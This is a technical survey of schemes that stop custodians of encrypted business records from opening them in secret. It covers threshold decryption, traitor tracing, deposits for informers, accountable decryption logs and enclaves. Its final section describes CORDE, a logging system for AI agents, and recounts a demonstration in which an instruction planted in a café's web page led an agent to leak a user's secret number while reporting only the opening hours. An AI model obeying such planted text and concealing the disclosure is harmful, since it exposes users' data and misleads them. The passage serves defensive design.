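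Having two ways to recover the same key can avoid the veto. One nominee from each side and one neutral can open a record together, which makes it easy when both sides agree. Any three of five neutrals can also open it without the firms, so a contested record can still be opened. During setup, each contributor splits its secret twice, once for each route, using fresh random numbers. The buyer's nominee and two neutrals then can't combine their pieces, because the pieces come from different splits. The extra route gives people another way to collude, which raises the chance of someone secretly reading a record from 0.116% to 0.17%.

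In 1987, Mitsuru Ito, Akira Saito and Takao Nishizeki showed that secret sharing can implement any such rule, as long as a permitted group stays permitted when another custodian joins it. For complicated rules, the number of pieces each custodian must keep can grow very quickly.

Even with a plain threshold, a single share holder can sometimes block the process. In Arun and colleagues' design, a majority of the escrows can reveal an accusation, but any one of them can halt the protocol. The escrows compare accusations while these are still split into shares, which requires multiplying split secrets. With five escrows and a threshold of three, the shares of each secret are points on a parabola. The product of two parabolas is a polynomial of degree four, which takes five points to determine, so all five escrows must take part. If each escrow were independently unavailable 5% of the time, at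 least one would be missing 22.6% of the time. The others can identify an escrow that refuses to cooperate, and Arun and colleagues rely on this to deter refusals.

Three custodians are enough to open an order entry because threshold ElGamal never multiplies two split secrets. If the contract also required them to check a condition on the sealed contents, such as whether the quantity exceeds 1,000, a protocol of this kind would need all five custodians.

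## Can custodians who open records in secret be caught or deterred?

Any three custodians can read a record by exchanging decryption shares in private. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine an outsider who advertises online for the pieces of somebody's split secret, pays well for each one and promises the sellers immunity.

Even if the buyer later hands over what she bought, it may not show who sold it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, explain that in common threshold schemes any t custodians can calculate everybody else's key share. In the toy example, custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 3, 5 and 2. Three points fix the parabola, so they can compute custodian 4's share:

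f(4) = 1·3 − 3·5 + 3·2 = −6 = 5 (mod 11).

The same method gives 3 as custodian 5's share. The colluding custodians could then sell the shares of custodians 3, 4 and 5, and two of the three apparent sellers would be innocent. More cautious sellers would hand over the private key, 7, which any group of three could have produced. They could also hide the key inside a decoder, a program that turns any ciphertext into its plaintext.

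### Tracing a decoder to its makers

Traitor tracing began with products such as DVD players, each of which can decrypt a disc alone. In 2024, Boneh and colleagues extended it to threshold decryption. The tester feeds ciphertexts to a decoder and watches the output, without reading the decoder's code. Someone must first obtain the decoder. Boneh and colleagues assume a whistle-blower provides it, while Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues, in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application*, suggest that the police might buy a copy.

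The custodians receive keys that work equally well on genuine ciphertexts but give different results on test ciphertexts. Each ciphertext has a left part and a right part, and each custodian holds a key for only one of them. Canard, Papon and Phan build such keys in *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* by subtracting a secret shift from each key share. The method also works with the toy numbers, for example with a left shift of 4 and a right shift of 9. Custodian 1 gets a right key, 3 − 9 = 5 (mod 11). Custodians 2 and 3 get left keys, 5 − 4 = 1 and 2 − 4 = 9 (mod 11).

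The earlier ciphertext, (8, 16), now also has a left part, 8^4 = 2, and a right part, 8^9 = 9. Each custodian raises 8 to the power of their key and multiplies the result by the part they can use:

custodian 1: 8^5 · 9 = 6

custodian 2: 8^1 · 2 = 16

custodian 3: 8^9 · 2 = 18 (mod 23).

These are the same decryption shares as before, so the record opens normally. The tester then replaces the right part with a random number, say 3. Custodian 1's key gives 2 instead of 6, the combined mask becomes 3 instead of 12, and the decoder outputs 13 instead of 9, the data key. A decoder built from three left keys would still output 9, so at least one seller must hold a right key.

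A single test only divides the custodians into two groups, so the scheme uses many positions, each with its own left and right keys. Each encryption uses a random position. In a simple version with five positions, custodian 1 holds the right key only in position 1, custodian 2 only in position 2, and so on. A decoder built by custodians 1, 2 and 3 fails the test only in positions 1, 2 and 3, which identifies all three custodians.

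A fourth colluder defeats this simple version. In every position, at least three of the four hold left keys, so their decoder can ignore the right part and pass every test. Three sellers could also build a decoder that rejects positions 1, 2 and 3 but still opens about two fifths of the records. Boneh and colleagues therefore use fingerprinting codes, sets of much longer left-right patterns. An algorithm can then identify at least one seller from the test results, however the sellers mix their keys and even if the decoder rejects some positions. The probability that it identifies an innocent custodian is negligible. The ciphertexts stay short, but each custodian must store one key per position, and the number of positions grows roughly with the square of the number of custodians.

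### Sellers who cannot decrypt alone

Custodians 1 and 2 could also sell a decoder that needs one more decryption share, perhaps because the buyer controls custodian 3. The tester can try each of the five custodians' shares in turn. If the decoder works with a share from 3, 4 or 5 but not with one from 1 or 2, it must already contain the keys of 1 and 2, because their shares add nothing.

This trial and error fails with large groups. Suppose there are 3,000 custodians with a threshold of 1,000, and 500 of them sell a decoder that works only when given exactly 500 shares, all from custodians outside the coalition. The chance that 500 custodians picked at random include no sellers is less than 1 in 10^43. Boneh and colleagues show that tracing is impossible in such cases.

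A tester can still confirm a list of suspects. The tester divides the other custodians into groups just large enough to complete the decoder. For the list to be confirmed, the decoder must work with every group and stop working whenever a suspect replaces a group member. If it still works after a swap, the list includes an innocent custodian or omits a seller.

Confirmation also fails if the decoder accepts only a few particular groups of custodians. Boneh and colleagues exclude such decoders from their analysis, but they are easy to make when there are only five custodians. If custodians 1 and 2 know that the buyer controls custodian 3, they can build a decoder that accepts only custodian 3's share. The tester then cannot distinguish custodians 1 and 2 from custodians 4 and 5.

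The confirmation method also uses a list of all the key shares, and nobody should have such a list for sealed records. Each custodian could instead compute a decryption share for a worthless test record, although the sellers might refuse.

### What the later schemes add

TDH2 protects against altered ciphertexts by including a proof that each ciphertext is well formed. The 2024 scheme lacks this protection, but adding the same proof could let a decoder recognise a tester's ciphertexts, which are deliberately malformed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use signatures instead. The sender creates a new signing key for each ciphertext and ties the encryption to it. Nobody else can alter the ciphertext and sign it again, but a tester can sign a malformed ciphertext of their own.

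Another problem is that only the holder of a secret tracing key can run the tests. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) removes the need for this key, so an accused custodian can have anyone repeat the test. The paper's lattice scheme also lets anyone run the test and should resist quantum computers.

*Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reduces the sizes of keys and ciphertexts. In earlier schemes, these grew at least with the cube root of the number of custodians, unless the scheme relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, an extremely demanding technique. In the new scheme they grow only with powers of the logarithm of that number, which matters for thousands of custodians but hardly for five. The paper also has a lattice version, in which secrecy starts to fail with fewer custodians than it takes to open a record.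 Canard, Papon and Phan point out that a coalition whose size falls between these two numbers can learn something about the secret without being traceable.

*Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) shows that existing tracing techniques are vulnerable when the buyer is a custodian, and addresses this by identifying several sellers instead of one. *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Partial-Insider Resilience* (Bormet and Othman, 2026) deals with colluders who use decryption shares that honest custodians published in normal operation. These shares can help the colluders escape tracing or even frame the honest custodians. Custodians of sealed records can reduce this risk by encrypting their shares to the adjudicator. The paper's scheme also needs no trusted dealer.

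Catching more sellers requires longer ciphertexts. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, prove that with all existing techniques, naming a of t sellers requires a ciphertext that grows at least in proportion to

(a − 1)/(t − a + 1).

For a threshold of 100, this ratio is about 1 for 50 sellers, 8 for 90 and 49 for 99. Naming nearly all the sellers therefore takes ciphertexts that grow with t. The paper also gives a scheme that can name t sellers, using ciphertexts that grow with t². With a threshold of three, even t² is only nine, so the bound is not a serious obstacle in the order case.

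### Selling one record at a time

Sellers can avoid all these tests by keeping the decoder and offering a decryption service. The buyer sends them a ciphertext anonymously and gets the plaintext back. If the sellers receive a malformed ciphertext, they can shut the service down. Boneh and colleagues concede that this defeats their tracing methods, which assume that the decoder has no memory of earlier requests. They mention that more complex methods may apply.

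They expect buyers of such a service to dislike it, because the sellers see the plaintext first and could use it themselves. That is a good argument for pending blockchain transactions, where a few seconds' lead is worth money, but a much weaker one for a parts order from last March. A competitor who wants to know the parts buyer's spending limit loses little if three custodians see it too, and probably doesn't mind waiting a week.

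An investigator could ask a suspected seller to decrypt a decoy record. Getting the plaintext back would prove that a quorum was selling access, but would not reveal its members. Tracing also fails if the custodians read records for their own use. It is most useful when a buyer wants lasting access to many clients' logs, which is the most damaging kind of sale but perhaps not the most common.

### Deposits and informers

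Every secret opening has at least three witnesses, if three separate custodians take part. Several designs pay one of them to report the others.

Zhang and colleagues have each custodian lock up a deposit c and earn a fee of a·c on it. An accuser puts up a stake and submits a custodian's valid decryption share before its official release. If the share is genuine, the accuser receives the custodian's deposit. The custodians' joint gain from colluding must stay below

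(1 + a)·c·t.

With deposits of €10,000, a fee of 5% and three colluders, the limit is €31,500. This assumes the colluders are certain to be caught. But the accuser needs the proof that normally accompanies a decryption share, and colluders can leave it out when they exchange shares.

*Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which custodians get their deposits back once the agreed condition is met. If they decrypt early, at least one of them can take all the others' deposits. The paper concludes that custodians who care only about money would not collude, and it reports a prototype. It claims to make collusion considerably harder, but not to solve the problem.

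Yakira and colleagues analyse in detail a custodian's choice whether to inform on the others. With a threshold of three, their rule pays the informer two deposits, and every other custodian loses theirs. If the deposit were €10,000, the informer would receive €20,000. If nobody informed, each of three colluders might instead collect a bribe of, say, €15,000.

| One colluder's choice | The others keep quiet | Another colluder tries to inform |
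|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | Gains €15,000 | Loses €10,000 |
| Inform | Gains €20,000 | Gains €20,000 if first, otherwise loses €10,000 |

Informing is the better choice in both columns, so no colluder can trust the other two. The colluders can restore trust with a private contract in which each locks up more than €5,000, to be destroyed if anyone informs. They lose nothing if they all keep quiet. Yakira and colleagues propose making the official deposits so high that colluders cannot afford matching side deposits.

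Deciding what an informer should submit as evidence is harder. In Yakira and colleagues' scheme, the evidence can be the private key, but publishing that key would open every sealed record. An informer could prove that they know the key without revealing it, but colluders who only combine decryption shares never learn it. They learn only the data key and the plaintext, both of which the operator has had from the beginning. If knowing these were enough to prove collusion, the buyer could give them to one custodian and frame the rest.

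*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme designed to let at least one colluder prove any illegal reconstruction of the secret. It should also prevent anyone from framing an honest custodian, even if the person who split the secret conspires with all the other custodians. Signing each share would not achieve this, because colluders can strip off the signatures or use multiparty computation to recover the secret without showing each other their shares.

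Dziembowski and colleagues make reconstruction depend on an enormous number of hashes, which one computer can calculate quickly but, they assume, a multiparty computation cannot. To finish in reasonable time, the colluders must do some of the work outside the protected computation, and this gives one of them the evidence to denounce another. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extend the scheme to colluders who use a trusted third party. Neither scheme deters a single entity that controls t shares, because it has no accomplice who might inform on it.

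Dziembowski and colleagues designed their scheme for secrets that will eventually become public, such as sealed bids, and the deposits stay locked until after they do. A sealed record may have to remain secret for ten years, and perhaps nobody will ever open it officially, so the custodians' money would be locked up for the whole period. The contract holding the money would also need a way to check whether an opening was authorised, or an informer could collect a reward for reporting a legitimate one.

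### When a bribe exceeds the expected penalty

A custodian who cares only about money will accept a bribe that exceeds q·L, where q is the chance of being caught and named, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose a custodian who is named loses a €10,000 deposit and €50,000 in future fees, so L is €60,000. If each of three colluders has a 40% chance of being named, each will want more than €24,000. The briber must then pay more than €72,000 in total, and the disputed 3,600 units are worth only €72,000.

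This assumes that discovery exposes all three. If there is a 40% chance of discovery but tracing names only one colluder, each has a 13.3% chance of being that one, and €24,000 is enough to bribe all three. More generally, the total bribe must exceed

p · m · L,

where p is the chance of discovery and m is the number of colluders named. The threshold t does not appear in this formula. If tracing names only one seller, a higher threshold means more people to persuade but does not increase the total bribe. This is a strong reason to prefer schemes that name several sellers, even with longer ciphertexts.

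The chance of discovery is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it is probably very low for a single sale. If it is 1%, each custodian would have to face a loss of €2.4 million to be deterred from taking a €24,000 bribe, even if all the colluders were named. Few audit firms or arbitration bodies would risk that much to look after an order log.

### Penalties for the innocent

Under Yakira and colleagues' rule, every custodian except the informer loses their deposit, because the evidence does not show who took part. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 could therefore open a record together and have custodian 1 inform. Custodian 1 would gain €20,000, exactly enough to repay 2 and 3 for their lost deposits, so the attack would cost the three of them nothing overall. Custodians 4 and 5 would lose €10,000 each despite having done nothing.

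Gong, Kate and colleagues show in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* that a plain threshold, which lets any t custodians open a record, cannot rule out false blame, because any group of t can do what any other can. They therefore restrict which groups may open a record. In an example with seven custodians, only 7 of the 35 possible groups of three are allowed, chosen so that any two custodians belong to exactly one group. If only custodians 1 and 4 report a secret opening, the third participant must be custodian 5, because the only allowed group containing both 1 and 4 also contains 5.

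Some combinations of three absent custodians can block this arrangement, whereas a 3-of-7 threshold still works with any four absent. If each custodian independently has a 5% chance of colluding and a 5% chance of being absent, this arrangement has a 0.087% chance of a secret reading and the same chance of failing to open a record. Both are slightly lower than with a 3-of-5 threshold, but this arrangement needs two more custodians.

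The restricted groups protect innocent custodians, but the reward scheme used with them deters collusion only if no custodian is malicious, meaning willing to lose money to do harm. A simpler scheme rewards the first custodian who proves collusion and penalises everyone else. If three custodians are needed to open a record, this scheme still works when one of them is malicious. If two are malicious, a third who wants money can join them to open the record, then report the collusion first and keep the reward.

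Tracing can also lead to the wrong people, because it identifies keys, not the people who used them. If a hacker steals three key shares and builds a decoder, the tests will point to the custodians whose shares were stolen. A contract could still penalise them for poor security, but it should not treat them as if they had sold their shares.

Financial penalties have little effect on an intelligence service that steals the shares, or on an official whose superiors order them to cooperate. Gong and colleagues consider the case of t malicious custodians hopeless, since those custodians can reconstruct the secret whenever they like.

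## How can every opening be made to leave a public trace?

Decryption is a calculation that leaves the ciphertext unchanged, so anyone who holds both the key and the ciphertext can do it on an offline computer without anyone else knowing. Tracing and rewards for informers help only if a stolen key turns up for sale or a colluder talks. Accountable decryption is meant to make it impossible to decrypt a record without leaving evidence that others can see.

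Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, illustrates the aim with a story from his teenage years. He wanted to go out in the evening without telling his parents where, but they wanted clues for the police in case he did not come back. So he left them a sealed envelope describing his plans. If he came home on time, he could take the envelope back and see that nobody had opened it.

A sealed envelope shows whether it has been opened, and once it is returned, the person who held it can no longer read it. An encrypted file has neither property, because decrypting it leaves no mark and the holder may have kept a copy. Ryan tries to restore only the first property. He requires that decryption unavoidably creates evidence, that whoever decrypts the data cannot suppress this evidence undetected, and that the people who encrypted the data can learn something from the evidence.

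### A device that checks a log

Ryan puts the private key in a hardware device that never releases it. Requests to decrypt go into a public log, a Merkle tree that only grows. The device also stores a signing key and H, the last root of the log it has seen.

Suppose the log contains seven requests, numbered 0 to 6, and an arbitrator wants to open the disputed order:

1. She adds her request to the log as entry 7.
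2. The log's maintainer gives her the new root H′ and two proofs. The proof of presence shows that her request is in the log. The proof of extension shows that the new log contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.
3. She passes the request, H′ and both proofs to the device.
4. The device checks the proofs, decrypts the data key and replaces H with H′.

In this case, four hashes are enough for both proofs. One covers entries 0 to 3, one covers entries 4 and 5, and the other two are the hashes of entries 6 and 7. The first three must combine into H, and all four must combine into H′.

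Without the proof of presence, a dishonest requester could get the record decrypted by showing the device a valid log that does not contain her request. Without the proof of extension, she could build a private log containing only her request, have the device decrypt the record, and then delete that log, so her request would never appear in the public log. With both checks, the device rejects the private log because it does not continue from H.

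She can still succeed if the log's maintainer helps her. The maintainer copies the public log, adds her request to the copy and shows only the copy to the device. The copy extends H, so the device accepts it. The log now has two branches, and the public sees only one. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, faces the same danger, and researchers have proposed that observers compare the roots they have seen. Ryan considers this insufficient here because the device cannot reliably take part in these comparisons.

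He therefore has the device also sign its current root together with a fresh value that nobody could have predicted, so that nobody can pass off a signature made before the log split as a current one. The value could be a hash of random numbers from the two firms, or the date and a stock exchange's closing figure. The firms then check that the signed root belongs to the log they know. After a secret opening, this check fails, and the device cannot return to the public branch because its stored root includes the hidden request.

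The failed check shows that a hidden branch exists, but not which records somebody opened on it. The check also happens only at the next signature, so if a device signs once a day, detection can take up to a day. Someone could also deny the firms access to the log or the device. Ryan advises users in that position to assume that the agreement on accountability has broken down.

### Several custodians instead of one device

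*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) replaces the single device with several trustees, who correspond to the custodians of a sealed record. Each trustee has a key share, stores the last root it received and runs the same checks before computing its part of the decryption. The protocol is meant to guarantee that if an honest person encrypts a secret and somebody else later learns it, the person who encrypted it will find the decryption request in the log, provided they can read and verify the log.

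Cheval and colleagues verified the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that none exists within its model. Their proof includes the log's Merkle tree, whereas earlier proofs for related systems treated the log as a simple list or a trusted database.

The guarantee assumes that the custodians behave correctly. Three custodians who keep their key shares on ordinary servers can decrypt a record without checking the log. The log is therefore an effective check only if each share is kept in hardware that its custodian cannot override, and attackers have broken such hardware before.

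The log records each decryption, but not who reads the entry afterwards. Once the adjudicator has the buyer's order entry, she can forward it to a competitor without adding anything to the log. The buyer's own readable copy can also leak. In that case, an empty log helps honest custodians by suggesting that the leak came from somewhere else.

### Evidence without special hardware

Colluding custodians who use multiparty computation see only the plaintext, not each other's decryption shares, so none of them has evidence to publish. In 2024, James Chiang and colleagues proposed encryption with self-incriminating proofs to prevent this. In the threshold version, at least one custodian who takes part in a decryption learns a proof of it, even if the group uses multiparty computation. That custodian can expose the others at any time. The scheme relies on the same kind of assumption about hashing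 as secret sharing with snitching does.

A single key holder would delete such a proof. Chiang and colleagues therefore also define a stronger version, in which decryption succeeds only if the proof becomes public. One general way to force publication is witness encryption, which lets people decrypt a message only if they have a solution to a stated problem. The solution could be signatures from most of a blockchain's validators on a block that contains the decryption request. Nobody would then need to hold a private key for decryption.

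No practical witness encryption exists for arbitrary problems. The validators could also sign a block in private and never publish it, so the firms would have to trust the validators as they now trust the custodians.

### A working system and its weak point

*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues) defines accountable decryption by two properties. *Non-repudiation* means someone who decrypts against the agreed policy cannot escape punishment. *Non-frameability* means nobody can have an honest decryptor punished. A decryptor who works alone can withhold the evidence, so Li and colleagues add a trustee that holds the key. The trustee must hand out working keys and truthful evidence.

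PORTEX runs the trustee's key generator in an Intel SGX enclave. Like the searchable log of Waters and colleagues, it uses identity-based encryption, but each message's public key combines the recipient's identity with a new serial number. Recipients learn the serial number only when the ciphertext arrives, so they must request a new key for each message. A log manager outside the enclave records the signed request. Before issuing the key, the enclave checks proofs that the request is in the log and that the new log extends the old one. A judge can later compare the entry with the policy, which might allow decryption only between 3 and 5 p.m. on a certain day.

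Li and colleagues report that with 300,000 entries in the log, a decryption takes about 5.5 milliseconds and identifying a decryptor who broke the policy takes 69 milliseconds. The decryption figure probably covers only part of the process, since the steps in their detailed timings add up to about 67 milliseconds. The identification figure is the time to find an improper request in the log, so it does not cover decryptions that bypassed the log. Either speed is more than enough for a parts order.

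Li and colleagues also consider an enclave under an attacker's control. To detect this, inspectors pose as ordinary users and request keys. They would notice a key without a log entry, an entry without a key, or a key that does not work. The two firms could do the same by sealing worthless records and having them opened. But an attacker who answers every normal request correctly and secretly decrypts other records would pass these tests. PORTEX can expose this attacker only if an unauthorised key is later found. Each recipient contributes a secret random number to their own key, so a second working key must have come from the trustee.

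The paper further claims that an attacker who controls the enclave cannot read the messages, but its own equations contradict this. The public key includes Y and X = g^x, where x is the enclave's master secret. A ciphertext contains X^s and the message multiplied by the mask e(g, Y)^s, where s is random and e is a pairing. An attacker who knows x can compute

(X^s)^(1/x) = g^s

e(g^s, Y) = e(g, Y)^s.

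This is the mask, so the attacker can read the message without anyone's key. The attack never produces a second key, so no such key can turn up later to expose it. The paper's proof covers only an attacker who tries to guess the recipient's random numbers. Splitting x among several custodians' enclaves would at least force the attacker to break into more than one.

### What an entry should contain

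The designs leave the contents of a log entry largely open. For the disputed order, a useful entry might have these fields:

| Field | In the disputed order | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Hash of the encrypted order entry | Both firms can recognise the record |
| Requester | The supplier, with its signature | Somebody is answerable for the request |
| Recipient | The arbitrator's public key | Shows who could read the plaintext |
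| Legal basis | Contract clause, case number, commitment to the supporting documents | A reviewer can demand the documents later |
| Scope | The order, its confirmation and the amendment | Shows whether the opening went too far or not far enough |
| Time | When the request entered the log, and the earliest time for decryption | Allows an objection in time |

The request has to be in the log before anyone can decrypt, so its entry cannot show which custodians later took part. A second entry after the opening could list them, as the 2026 design for auditing blockchain finance does with its regulators.

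Because the entry comes first, the custodians can also agree to wait. If they respond only to requests that have been in the log for seven days, the buyer has a week to object, or to point out that the supplier left out the amendment. The wait matters little in a dispute that takes weeks anyway, but urgent cases would need an exception.

The log should have a separate entry for each record. Otherwise, a single entry could cover all 1,000 records, because Ryan's device accepts a set of requests at once. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, applies this rule to police access to encrypted messages. Under his proposal, a messaging company must log each warrant before a suspect's phone will upload its messages. Each entry covers only one device, so the length of the log would reveal mass surveillance.

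The buyer's other suppliers could learn from a fully readable log entry that the buyer is in a dispute. The log could instead contain salted commitments to the firms' names and the case number, with only the firms and a reviewer getting the salts. Ryan describes a version that reveals even less. Each decryption leaves a unique value that nobody can link to a particular ciphertext, so users can count the openings but can't tell which records were opened. This is too little for the two firms, because they need to know whether their own record was opened.

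### Secret orders

Sometimes the operator should not learn about an opening immediately. If a regulator suspects the purchasing manager of taking kickbacks, an entry naming the record would warn her while she can still destroy other evidence.

American courts have long dealt with this problem. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests for user data from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Many such requests are backed by court orders, which judges often seal so that the suspects do not find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, found that courts forget many of these orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. The suspects cannot appeal orders they do not know about, and the companies have little reason to appeal. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order, giving details such as the kind of data, the suspected crime and how long the seal will last.

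In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) turn this idea into a cryptographic system. The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger, along with at least the seal's expiry date. After that date, anyone can demand the order and check it against the commitment. Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the approach once "this proof of concept becomes reality" (MIT CSAIL, 2018).

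Even when an order's secrecy has an expiry date, the court may forget to release the order. For sealed records, the requester could instead encrypt the full notice to a group like ETHTID's council, which publishes sealed messages at an agreed time. The custodians would check the encrypted notice before opening anything. The notice would then be published even if everyone had forgotten about it, but the court could not extend the secrecy if the investigation ran late.

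Zero-knowledge proofs can show that people are following an order while it is still secret. In Frankle and colleagues' system, the police post a commitment to their request and prove that it names the same account as the judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the police can prove that it matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one.

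Each proof is 287 bytes. Creating one takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and checking it against 1,000 orders takes about a third of a second. The system needs a trusted setup, because anyone who knows the random numbers used in the setup could prove false statements. The proofs in the prototype show only that two hidden values match, not that the judge had good reason to sign the order.

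The ledger can also provide totals without revealing individual cases. Each judge splits a count, such as the number of orders issued against Google in six months, into twelve random numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of twelve appeals courts. The courts jointly compute the nationwide total, and each judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one court keeps its numbers secret. In Frankle and colleagues' simulation on a single computer, this took under 20 seconds for 1,000 judges, not counting the time to collect the numbers. For sealed records, totals are safe only if they cover many clients. If a report covered only two firms and showed one secret opening, the manager would learn almost everything she wanted to know.

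Accountable decryption could close a gap in Frankle and colleagues' ledger. If the police and the company collude, they can exchange data without recording it in the ledger. For sealed records, the custodians' devices could decrypt only after the log contains a commitment to the order and a valid proof. Investigators could still keep their work secret, but they could not skip the log entry.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) addresses a harder case, in which the rules are secret too. An agency can prove that its hidden records comply with hidden rules, and it cannot back-date the records. In one variant, it must pay fees for violations without revealing what they were. Such a proof can assure the public that an agency followed its rules, but not that the rules are reasonable, since a secret rule might permit almost anything. The conditions for opening sealed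 records should therefore be public wherever possible, even if a particular opening has to stay secret for a while.

### Who reads the log, and what follows

Somebody must judge whether each opening was justified, and the person under investigation cannot do this when the order is secret. Kleppmann gives the job to an oversight board in each country. The company must send the board every warrant and reveal which device the warrant targets. The board checks that the warrant is genuine and legal and that it names an individual suspected of a serious crime. The board also has legal powers to stop abuse.

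Kleppmann recognises that the board might become too docile. He relies on the public count of warrants to prevent this, since civil-liberties groups could see a rise and press the board to be stricter. But he also lets the company add fake entries to hide the exact number and timing. If the company always publishes 100 entries a month, nobody outside can see the real warrants rise from 5 to 80. A delayed but accurate total would preserve the outside pressure without revealing when the police obtained a particular warrant.

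In an ordinary dispute, the two firms can watch the public log themselves. Each has a list of its own ciphertext hashes, and a simple program can alert it when one appears. The rival suppliers whose prices are in the buyer's records cannot do this because they do not know which records mention them, and neither can a job applicant whose data is in a recruiting agent's records. Someone has to inform them, and the contract should specify whether that is the operator or the custodians.

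Li and colleagues mention loss of a deposit or a lower credit rating as punishments but do not work out the details. Frankle and colleagues leave sanctions to the legal system, though they suggest that judges check the ledger when the police present data as evidence. An arbitrator could similarly refuse to consider a record that has no entry in the log. This would deter a supplier who wants to win the case, but not a competitor who only wants to know the buyer's prices.

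A reliable log makes custodians much more expensive to bribe. In the earlier example, each custodian who is named loses €60,000. If the chance of discovery is 1%, a total of €1,800 is enough to bribe all three. If the log makes discovery certain, the total must exceed €180,000, which is more than the €72,000 in dispute.

This calculation holds only if somebody recognises the opening as improper. Corrupt custodians could accept an invented case number, and their log entry would look like any other. So a reviewer has to request the supporting documents for at least a random sample of openings and compare them with the commitment in the log.

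A sanction cannot make a record secret again, but a prompt entry can limit the damage because it shows the buyer exactly which record somebody has read. If the record contained the buyer's spending limit, the buyer can change the limit before the next negotiation. The buyer can also warn the rival suppliers that their prices have been disclosed, although the suppliers cannot undo the disclosure.

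## Can trusted hardware hold the key and apply the release rules?

The logs in the last section work only if custodians cannot override their own hardware. If such hardware exists, a single machine could also replace the custodians. It would hold the whole key and run a program that applies the release rules. This would remove the risk of a custodian being bribed, but the firms would have to trust the program's author and the company that made the chip.

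### How an enclave would open a record

An enclave runs a program in memory that neither the rest of the machine nor the machine's owner is supposed to be able to read. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

The firms cannot look inside the enclave either, so they need remote attestation to prove that it is running the program they agreed on. At startup, the processor hashes the program and its settings to produce a value called the measurement. It then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the chip maker has certified. In the formal description by Li and colleagues, the signature also covers the program's input and output, so if the output is a public key, the report shows that this program produced that key inside a genuine enclave.

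An enclave could handle the order dispute as follows:

1. The two firms agree on a release program, compile it themselves and note its measurement.
2. A neutral host starts the program, which generates a key pair inside the enclave.
3. The processor signs a report with the measurement and the public key, and the firms check it.
4. The firms seal their entries as before, but encrypt each data key to the enclave's public key.
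5. In the dispute, the supplier sends the enclave an encrypted data key, its label and a request signed by the arbitrator.
6. The program checks the request against its rules, decrypts that one data key and encrypts it to the arbitrator.

The program can also apply rules to a record's contents. Checking whether a sealed quantity exceeds 1,000 without revealing it might require all five custodians to take part. An enclave could instead decrypt the entry, compare the numbers and release only the answer.

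### Whom the firms still have to trust

The chip maker certifies the keys that sign the attestation reports, so it could vouch for enclaves that do not exist. The program's author could include a hidden rule that releases every data key. Attestation would confirm only that this program is running, so somebody the firms trust has to read the code.

Updates are harder to control. Any change to the program changes its measurement, so the old version needs a rule for handing the key to its successor. Whoever can satisfy this rule can approve a successor that opens all 1,000 entries. Banning updates would prevent this but leave every bug in place for as long as the records last. The rule could require signatures from both firms and an auditor, making them a small group of custodians who act only when the program changes.

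The program can check whether a request has a valid signature, but not whether a dispute exists. If somebody steals the arbitrator's signing key, the program will accept a forged request, whereas a human custodian might phone the arbitrator first. The host can also block every opening by switching the machine off.

Attestation does not show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the two, and none prevented an attacker from letting a client verify one server and then diverting its data to another. The flaw affects real systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

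Sealed records should be less exposed to such diversions, because the firms encrypt to a public key in the report instead of relying on a connection. But the firms must make sure at setup that the report comes from the neutral host's machine.

### CORDE, an agent system that logs disclosures

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a prototype for companies that run AI agents on users' private data. The agent and its model run in an enclave so that the company cannot read the prompts. But a useful agent has to send queries and orders to the outside world, and the company may need some information to investigate failures. CORDE therefore lets data derived from a user's prompts leave the enclave only after a log has recorded the exact content, the recipient and the stated reason. The log runs in a separate enclave, and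 users can inspect the entries about their own data.

In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and told it not to send the number to anyone. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction, and the agent sent the number to an outside address. Its answer mentioned only the opening hours, but the log contained the full request, including the number. The only reason given for the request was that the agent was running a tool the model had chosen, so the user had to find the leak from the request's content and recipient.

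CORDE's agent sends data out only after the log confirms that the entry for that disclosure is permanent. If it sent the data first and logged it afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave a disclosure without an entry. The programming library distinguishes confined data from declared data, and the functions that send data out accept only declared data. Confined data becomes declared only when its log entry is confirmed. When Shiina and colleagues made log entries fail on purpose, the matching disclosures did not go out.

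**Binding to one log.** The company could run two genuine logs, have the agent write to one and show the user the other. Both would pass attestation because they run the same program. To prevent this attack, called a split view, each log generates its own key pair and uses the public key as its name. The agent's enclave reports the name of the log it is bound to and cannot switch to another log later. The user checks the name before sending any data, and later accepts only entries that verify under that key. To show that no entries are missing, the log signs a fresh random number from the user together with the number of her latest entry. If her latest entry is number 19, she must receive entries 1 to 19.

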